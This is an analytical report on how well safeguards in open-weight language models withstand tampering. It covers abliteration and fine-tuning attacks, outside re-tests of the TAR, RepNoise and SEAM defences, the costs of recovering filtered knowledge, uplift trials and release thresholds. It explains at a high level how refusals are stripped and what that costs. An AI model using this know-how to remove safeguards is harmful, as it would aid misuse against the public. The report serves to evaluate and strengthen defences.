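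The largest models are harder for this attacker to modify. Gpt-oss-120b takes up about 61 gigabytes in the compressed form that OpenAI published, so it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed and would need at least 18 such chips. *Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, adds that abliterating models at frontier scale is uncertain and often degrades them. An attacker with little money may therefore have to choose between a smaller model that they can modify easily and a more capable one that they can't. They could avoid this choice by using prompts that get past the refusals, or a modified version that someone else has uploaded.

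Skill also matters after the modification, because the attacker has to judge the model's answers. *Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that exploits this. The developer trains the model so that, once someone removes its refusals, it often gives wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong. In dangerous fields, acting on a wrong answer wastes time and materials, so an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong would gain little. A trained virologist could catch some of the errors. A tester who measures only whether the model complies would miss the defence, and would need experts to grade the answers to see whether it worked.

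Guerra similarly argues that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a weapon. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She thinks that safeguards in models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. On this view, a model's safeguards matter most against a lone actor who can remove refusals but not run a large training project. OpenAI's study included a version of gpt-oss with refusals removed but no extra training in biology, which is fairly close to what such an actor could produce.

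What a low-budget attacker can do is also changing. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the need for engineering skill is an unreliable barrier because AI companies are trying to automate AI research. An attacker with a capable coding agent can have it do much of the work of fine-tuning, which leaves mostly the cost of computing. If this is right, an attacker who needed a team of specialists in 2025 may soon need only money and data, and more people will be able to modify the same gpt-oss weights as OpenAI did.

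## Measuring how long a safeguard resists tampering

An attacker with enough data and computing power can defeat any safeguard built into a model's weights, so testers need to measure how much of each it takes. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands before modification defeats it. Researchers often express it as a single number, such as the score after 500 steps of fine-tuning. That number describes one attacker with one budget, and the safeguard that holds up better at that budget can hold up worse at another.

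### Tamper resistance as a cost curve

Let S(B) be the highest score on a dangerous-capability test that an attacker with budget B can get from a model:

S(B) = max{ score after attack a : cost of a ≤ B }

The budget B can be measured in training steps, examples, compute or money. The curve never falls as B grows. It also gives C(M, s), the smallest budget that brings model M to score s.

Two invented safeguards show why one point on the curve isn't enough. Both protect a model that originally scored 70% on WMDP-Bio.

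| Attacker's budget | Score with safeguard A | Score with safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 27% | 45% |
| 500 steps | 68% | 47% |
| 5,000 steps | 69% | 50% |

A test with 100 steps would favour A, and a test with 500 would favour B. Which is better depends on the score that would worry the developer. If 40% is too high, A is better, because B fails within 100 steps and A does not. If the developer would worry only at 60%, B is better, because an attacker doesn't reach that score against B even after 5,000 steps.

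*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that makers of household safes state claims about tamper resistance more carefully. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and does not cover longer attacks or other tools.

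### TamperTest's average over the attack

To use more of the curve, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune a model on an attacker's data for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each step t they calculate a tamper resistance score,

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The product is low if the model either gives away hazardous knowledge or stops being useful. The tamper resistance integral adds up these scores over an attack of T steps:

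TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they are evidently averages over the attack, with the integral divided by its length.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and each has a safety of 0.75 until its safeguard collapses and 0.30 afterwards. If the first collapses at step 400 and the second at step 50, the averages are

0.6 × (400 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.30)/500 ≈ 0.40

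0.6 × (50 × 0.75 + 450 × 0.30)/500 ≈ 0.21

A test before and after the attack would rate the two models equal. The average is what a tester should expect if the number of steps the attacker can run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 500. But if the attacker can certainly run all 500, the two models are equally easy to exploit, and the difference between 0.40 and 0.21 is irrelevant.

Dahlgren and Muhamed found that a model's safeguards weaken unevenly during an attack and sometimes partly recover. An attacker would keep the most dangerous version, so averaging in later, safer versions makes the model look more resistant than it is.

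The product also makes it hard to compare different models. A very capable model with no safeguard might answer 80% of the questions correctly on every test, which gives 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A model that guesses at four-option questions would get 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, and a mediocre one that knows some biology could easily get 0.30. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest of the eleven models tested (0.358), perhaps partly because it knew less biology to begin with.

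Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316. This small difference doesn't show that the training helped, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a newer Llama version.

The TAR model came last, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing. The TAR model most likely often failed to give a usable answer, which would also explain its average capability of 0.144.

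### TAR's claims and the re-tests

TAR is the best-known attempt to make a model hard to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a Llama 3 model in which they had already suppressed hazardous knowledge. In each of 750 rounds, the software simulated fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps, checked how the attacked model handled hazardous text, and adjusted the original weights so that such attacks would achieve less. The training minimises

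λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights. L_TR is low if the model is still ignorant after an attack, L_retain is low if the unattacked model keeps its general ability, and the two λs set the balance between these aims.

In early experiments, the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss high. The model learned to make the first few steps of an attack go badly, but the attack then recovered quickly. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better and blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

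The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after fine-tuning attacks by 26 simulated adversaries. Under the same attacks, the score of a model with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of about 30% after correcting for guessing.

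Averaging over attacks understates the danger, because an attacker will use whichever one works. An average of 35.2% could mean that 21 attacks achieved nothing and the other five raised the score to 65%:

(21 × 28.1 + 5 × 65)/26 ≈ 35.2

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training.

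Qi and colleagues then attacked the public versions of TAR and RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, using only the kinds of attack that the defences were said to withstand. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings, and only shuffled the order of the training examples. The original code had switched shuffling off, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. With shuffling on, some attacks on both defences succeeded just because of the random order. If an attack works for 20% of random orders, someone who tries five has about a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5).

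The defences also became much less effective after other small changes, including different fine-tuning software, slightly different training settings and a new prompt template for the test. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method gives a model lasting protection against an attacker who adapts, although such defences may still make some attacks harder.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to only hundreds of steps and acknowledges discussions with several of the people who re-tested TAR.

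Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testing is around several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it seems because each step uses a batch of examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples. TAR's drop from thousands of steps to hundreds is clearer evidence that defences prove weaker under scrutiny than first claimed, because both figures are in steps.

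### Attacks without fine-tuning

TAR's developers tested it only against fine-tuning. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues instead tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, against abliteration and prefilling. SEAM trains a model so that each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also reduces its general ability. Harmful fine-tuning therefore ruins the model, but abliteration involves no fine-tuning steps.

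On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% for one with TAR. These results come from trying 96 versions of the edit on each request. When the researchers used a single version, chosen by its results on other requests, the SEAM model gave harmful answers 58% of the time and the TAR model 6%.

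SEAM clearly fails against abliteration. The case against TAR is less clear, partly because the paper gives two different figures for the full search on another set of requests, 33% in one table and 77% in another. The TAR model was also much weaker in general, scoring 47% on the MMLU general-knowledge exam compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues trained the TAR model themselves, using the version of the method that protects refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only a modest benefit for that version, with jailbreaks succeeding 64% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. The new experiment did not test whether abliteration can recover knowledge that TAR has suppressed, so it did not disprove TAR's main claim. It did show that a defence against fine-tuning gives little protection when an attacker can choose another method. *Beyond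 Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The table shows the share of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers that were harmful in a separate experiment.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
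|---|---|---|
| None added | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

A tester who tried only fine-tuning would conclude that TAR works and ART is useless, but one who tried only abliteration would rate ART above TAR. An attacker can use whichever method works better, so the relevant figure is the higher one in each row: 99%, 83%, 77% and 67%. The combination is the best of the four, but the model still answers two-thirds of the harmful requests.

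### Choosing attacks for a fair test

Any test gives only a lower bound on S(B), so testers need to vary the learning rate, the data, the random order and the method, much as TamperBench did. One run with the defender's preferred settings is very weak evidence of resistance.

Attackers also have to pay to search for settings that work. If the search takes 40 runs at $50 each, the first successful attack costs $2,000. Anyone who learns those settings can repeat the attack for $50, and anyone who downloads the modified model pays nothing. A tester should report both the cost of finding an attack and the cost of repeating it, because the search cost protects a model only until someone shares the settings or the modified model.

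Some of the attacks should be ones the defence was not trained against. As Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added new adversaries and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses. Patching is a sensible way to build a defence, but success against an attack the developers have just patched is poor evidence about the next one. TamperTest also has this problem. It adapted its four attacks from TAR's tests, and its main comparison used one learning rate. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the scores stayed stable when they varied the settings. But all four attacks were forms of full fine-tuning, and measuring them more often doesn't make up for leaving out LoRA and abliteration.

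Having outsiders choose the attacks also helps. The people who built a defence have spent months on the weaknesses they know about, and they have reason to stop looking for others once the results are good. Outsiders need access to the defended weights. Qi and colleagues could re-test TAR and RepNoise only because the developers had published those weights.

### Never teaching the material

All these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models without text on dual-use biology, so an attacker has to teach them that material rather than recover it.

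O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on expert-labelled biorisk papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not reduce their general ability. TamperTest's attacks lasted 500 steps of at most 16,384 tokens each, or about 8 million tokens in total, so the filtered models were tested with 20 times as many steps and at least 37 times as much text. This is much stronger evidence of resistance than there is for TAR or for unlearning, which fine-tuning often defeats within a few dozen steps.

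Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They add that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it covers a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, for example, had little apparent effect.

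An attacker can also supply the missing information without any training. Casper and colleagues report that one of the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper that contained the answer. Someone who runs the model themselves can connect it to a search engine to find such documents. Some unlearning methods kept models from answering this way, but fine-tuning undid that protection.

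It is still unclear how much this matters in practice. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, so a model that knows no virology might search badly or misread what it finds. Casper and colleagues know of no work that directly compares ignorant and knowledgeable models on complex, realistic tasks when both have search tools. Answering a question from a supplied page is much easier than planning a project from dozens of papers that partly contradict one another.

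Even 10,000 steps cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run on the model with 6.9 billion parameters takes close to 10 hours on a data-centre chip, or about $50. A rough calculation agrees with this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the run needs

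6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

At the price Maiwald and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, that comes to about $42.

They conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. This assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resisting attacks of that length. If the models had not fully recovered by then, $50 is a lower bound on the cost. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. Still, the cost of computing would have to be many times higher to deter a serious attacker on its own.

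### Recovery costs in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how the resources needed for recovery change with model size. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. These models predict hidden amino acids and can help estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and people could misuse them to help design dangerous pathogens.

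The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins and their close relatives in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size.

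The table gives the computing this took in exaFLOPs (10^18 operations each). The study converts computing to money at $4 per hour on an H100 chip, or about $3.30 per exaFLOP.

| Parameters | Computing to recover amino-acid prediction | Cost | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | no clear loss |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | no clear loss |
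| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The costs of recovering amino-acid prediction are for phages, which infect bacteria, and unclassified viruses. Recovery cost less for more worrying groups. In the 650-million-parameter model, it took only 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6, for pathogens of concern, and prediction for influenza A proteins had recovered by the first test.

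Larger models cost more to restore, but the table doesn't show how fast the cost would keep rising. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, size grew about 4 times and cost grew 9 to 16 times. Between 650 million and 3 billion, size grew nearly 5 times and cost grew only 3 to 6 times. Most of that last increase could come from the extra computing a larger model needs for each token. If cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which could be a minor expense. If it grew as fast as it did between the two smaller sizes, the cost would be $50,000 to $500,000, which could be a serious obstacle.

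The study also provides little direct evidence about language models. It covers a single design, with one training run per model, and these runs were shorter than those of the original models in that family. It tested ordinary full fine-tuning, and an attacker might find a method that requires fewer resources. Because Maiwald and colleagues withheld the weights and fine-tuning code to prevent misuse, outsiders can't easily look for such a method on these models.

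Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The study did not count the cost of collecting protein sequences because most of the relevant ones are public. Good documents on a hazardous laboratory technique may be much harder to find. One experiment suggests that permitted data is only a partial substitute. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on the measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral proteins, but the unfiltered model was still clearly better after the same training.

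### AI agents and the cost of an attack

None of these costs include the attacker's time. If coding agents take over fine-tuning, any measurement of tamper resistance could soon be out of date.

The total cost of an attack is roughly

total cost = labour + data + computing

If an attack takes $50 of computing and 40 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, it costs $4,050, excluding data. If an agent does the specialist's work for $100, the total falls to $150, and computing rises from about 1% of the cost to a third. Studies that report only computing costs therefore measure the part that agents reduce least, though agents could reduce it too by finding settings that need fewer steps.

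The objection applies more to some safeguards than to others. RepNoise and TAR held up under certain fine-tuning settings but failed when Qi and colleagues changed those settings slightly. An agent can try such changes all night, so a defence that depends on the attacker not finding the right settings will lose most of its value. A model that has never seen the material still has to be taught it, and an agent can't do that without the relevant documents, but it can search for public ones and sort them, which used to be skilled work.

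Defenders can use the same agents to search for attacks before release. This can reveal that a safeguard is weak, but it doesn't strengthen the safeguard, and attackers can keep searching with better agents long after release. To measure how much protection remains against an attacker with no expertise, a developer can give an agent the weights and a fixed budget, then record the best score it reaches. The result would hold only for that generation of agents, so the developer should report it with the date and the agent's name.

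## What the results imply for capability thresholds

To decide whether to publish a model's weights, a developer needs to know more than the best score an attacker could get from the model. It also has to determine whether the score reflects a real ability, whether that ability would help someone cause harm, and whether the help is large enough to reach its capability threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to publish a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

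OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on what people could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues describe the help novices would have to get as "meaningful counterfactual uplift", where "counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model. A test that consists only of questions to the model can't measure this uplift, because it involves no people.

### From score to ability

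Some published scores measure a model's compliance rather than its ability. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes how Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety as released and about 3 after abliteration, and every abliterated model failed the test. The nonprofit cautions that its benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". The result doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, contains any information an attacker needs.

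CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did, and in more detail, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. Experts have to grade the modified model's answers before a developer can compare such a result with a threshold.

### From ability to real-world help

The best evidence on the second step for biology comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants in both groups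 worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three of the cell, DNA and virus production tasks.

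Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people in either group finished for this result to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

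Other results point to a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes a slight disadvantage. They ran this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened their main one, so it deserves less weight.

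The chat logs help explain why models that beat experts on biology benchmarks helped beginners so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

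The trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which mostly scored higher on biology tests than even the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. If o3 and competing models barely improved completion rates, a modified gpt-oss probably wouldn't have improved them much more.

The trial offers only limited reassurance. The participants had four hours of training in using language models and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could spend months learning. Models have improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and these tasks would make success harder with or without a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of two funders with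 a seat on the trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main outcome in advance limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

In cybersecurity, a model can often carry out the task itself, so its ability translates more directly into help for an attacker. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases (*Open-weight models*, 2026). An attacker would still have to get victims to open the exploit and avoid detection, but would not need months of laboratory practice. The laboratory trial is therefore not a reason to discount a high cyber score.

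### From help to a threshold

Even a precise estimate of how much a model helps would not determine whether the help is "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful. They estimate that people with language models complete the three main tasks at 1.32 times the rate of people without them, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. An increase of that size would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%. If ten people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.66 to 0.87, and if 1,000 tried, from 66 to 87. The same amount of help could be tolerable in the first case and disastrous in the second, and no one can tell from testing a model how many people will try.

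Developers compare models with human experts on benchmarks to help judge whether they have reached a capability threshold. But OpenAI had not published the criteria for its High threshold that METR asked for, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. Wallace and colleagues describe the final judgement as a holistic process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. Some judgement is unavoidable, but if a company decides what counts as High after seeing the scores, outsiders can't tell whether it would also have judged a higher-scoring model to be below High.

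A developer can limit this problem by choosing the test and the threshold score before the model is finished. The threshold should be low enough to allow for uncertainty about how much real-world help a given score implies. The trial is a reason to set higher thresholds for multiple-choice biology tests than for tests in which a model completes a real task.

### A margin for better methods

An open release should be judged by the modified model's score plus a margin for methods that people will discover later. A developer that repeats its tests with a better method can't act on the result if the weights are already public. A reasonable rule is to publish only if

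s + e + m < T

where s is the best score of any modified version, e is the statistical error in that score, m is the margin for future methods and T is the threshold.

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 60% on a private test of 200 questions about fixing failed experiments, which experts grade. The released model scores 12% because it refuses most of the questions. The best modified version scores 52%. For a score of 52% on 200 questions, the 95% error is

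1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. The developer also expects better methods to add 6 points over the next two years.

| What the developer counts | Score to compare with 60% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 12% | Publish |
| Best modified version | 52% | Publish |
| Modified version plus error | 59% | Publish, narrowly |
| Modified version plus error and margin | 65% | Do not publish |

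Using 800 questions would halve the error to about 3.5 points, but the total would still be 61.5%. More questions give a better estimate of what today's methods achieve, but they don't help predict what next year's methods will achieve.

The 6-point margin is the hardest number to justify. A developer could estimate it by applying current methods to an older open-weight model, with the same budget as the original test. If the best score was 40% when the model came out and is 46% two years later, better methods have added 6 points. The developer could repeat this with several old models and use the largest gain.

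The gains in the few known cases differ widely. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's extra methods barely raised gpt-oss's scores, while Z.ai's further training turned GLM-5.2 into the far stronger GLM-5.3. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, so its gain is too large to use as a standard margin, but it shows that a margin based only on gpt-oss could be much too small.

The margin has to cover the period in which people would still want to attack the model. If a stronger open-weight model appears within a year, most attackers will probably switch to it, so a developer that expects its model to become obsolete is relying on someone else to publish a more dangerous one. If every developer respects the threshold, a stronger model may not appear, and attackers will keep working on the ones they have.

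Someone who dislikes open models could choose a margin large enough to forbid release, which is a good reason to fix the margin before the test, publish the evidence for it, and use the same method for every model. The margin should still be above zero, because a margin of zero amounts to predicting that nobody will ever find a better way to modify the model.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The rule compares a model with a fixed threshold, so it measures absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. In terms of test scores, the two comparisons are

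absolute: is s_new below T?

marginal: how large is s_new − s_existing?

where s_existing is the best score an attacker can get from what is already available.

OpenAI made both comparisons before it released gpt-oss and concluded that the modified model was below the High capability threshold and added little to what other open models could do.

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models. The argument for using it is that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its improvements.

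The argument for judging models by absolute risk is that an existing model may itself be too dangerous. If one developer publishes such a model by mistake, a purely marginal test allows everyone else to publish equally dangerous ones. Attackers could then choose the version that is easiest to modify or cheapest to run.

A comparison of scores can miss added risk, because a new open model with the same score as an older one could add considerable risk if it is much cheaper. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for 80 tasks with the first model and about 3,570 with the second. These figures use advertised prices, and someone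 running the weights on their own hardware would have different costs.

The marginal comparison also depends on which models count as "existing". OpenAI included closed models such as o3. This is reasonable because attackers can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards, but its developer can still watch for misuse and cut off access. Nobody can monitor or withdraw every copy of an open-weight model, so releasing one adds risk even if it is no more capable than existing closed models. The main comparison should therefore be with other open-weight models, modified with the same methods and budget.

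Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. That is also a reason to give more weight to absolute risk, since a developer that misjudges the threshold can't correct the mistake.

### The ratchet problem

A series of releases can pass the threshold even if each adds very little. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the best existing open model scores 50% after modification, and developers may publish anything that adds no more than 3 points. Four releases could then raise the best score to 53%, 56%, 59% and 62%. All four pass the marginal test, and the last is above the threshold. In general, if each release adds d points to a starting score of s₀, the series passes the threshold once the number of releases n satisfies

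n > (T − s₀) / d

which here is 10/3, so the fourth release passes it. If four companies each published one model a year, this would take a year.

Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump.

General capability scores have already risen in small steps. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

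| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each score's uncertainty range is 9 to 11 points wide, so a developer could have argued that its model was not clearly better than the previous one. Yet the estimates rose by 5.8 points in nine months, from below o3's score (147.3) to above GPT-5's (150.0). The index measures general ability, not danger, so these scores do not show that any of the models passed a dangerous-capability threshold.

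One remedy is to measure every release against the same starting point. If developers could add at most 3 points in total to the best score at the start of the year, the second model in the invented series would exceed the limit. But someone would have to track the total, and companies in different countries would have to accept it. A fixed ceiling is simpler because each developer can check its own model against it. Below the ceiling, developers can still use marginal risk to help decide how much further testing a release needs.

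The ceiling is hardest to apply when someone else has already published a model above it. Suppose a rival's model scores 62% after modification. Withholding a new model that also scores 62% would prevent little harm unless it is cheaper or easier to use than the rival's, but publishing one that scores 68% would make things worse. A developer could reasonably publish the 62% model and withhold the 68% one. Attackers would already have the ability that the ceiling was meant to keep from them, but governments and other defenders could still treat a score above the ceiling as a sign that they need to prepare.

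### What has changed since gpt-oss

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it was treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues judged that frontier models at the time were well below High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity.

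Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January, or 8 points on its index. It describes this as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. In a longer attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

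On one set of cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 therefore roughly matched a closed model that OpenAI had treated as High. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is High, because OpenAI applied the label as a precaution and GLM-5.2 did less well on the longer attack. OpenAI argued that even a modified version of gpt-oss stayed below a closed model it considered safe, but that argument would be much harder to make for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity.

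By October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't necessarily mean that open models were falling further behind. AISI notes that closed models made some of their largest recorded jumps in April 2026, and that its figures can't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the lag stayed between four and seven months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability in the first few months of 2027.

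All these estimates probably understate what attackers can do with open models. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lag measured on released versions shows how long an open model takes to catch up without modification, and further training could shorten it.

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards. A developer can extend this period by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, Axios reported. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Two weeks is short for this purpose. A 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, quotes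 the view that substantial research during a staged release takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### What the rules require

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might under its own Preparedness Framework, which does not bind other developers. The European Union has the strongest legal requirement. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first attempt worldwide to manage AI risk through binding rules of this kind.

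Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models should bring out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and fine-tuning is one of the listed methods. Realistic misusers of an open-weight model have its weights, so a prompt-only test would be hard to reconcile with the code. But the code doesn't specify a number of training steps, a budget or a margin for future methods, so two developers could both claim to follow it after simulating very different attackers.

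In the United States, CAISI tests open-weight models after release, but its July report on GLM-5.2 did not cover modified versions. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of some closed models to measure their full ability, but left every model's built-in refusals intact. It therefore calls its safeguard results for open models a lower bound. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's exploit-development score, since the model never refused a task in CAISI's separate safeguard test of such work. CAISI did not measure what further training could add.

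The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models excludes open models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review should cover them, and notes that little is publicly known about the programme. Excluding them is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a review before release is most useful for a model that its developer can't withdraw.

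RAND's review of 37 model families found that most developers do not fill this gap themselves. Only one family fully met all four criteria, which are labelled PE1 to PE4 for "proportional evaluation". Paskov and colleagues wrote the criteria to cover risks specific to open weights that evaluations designed for closed models miss.

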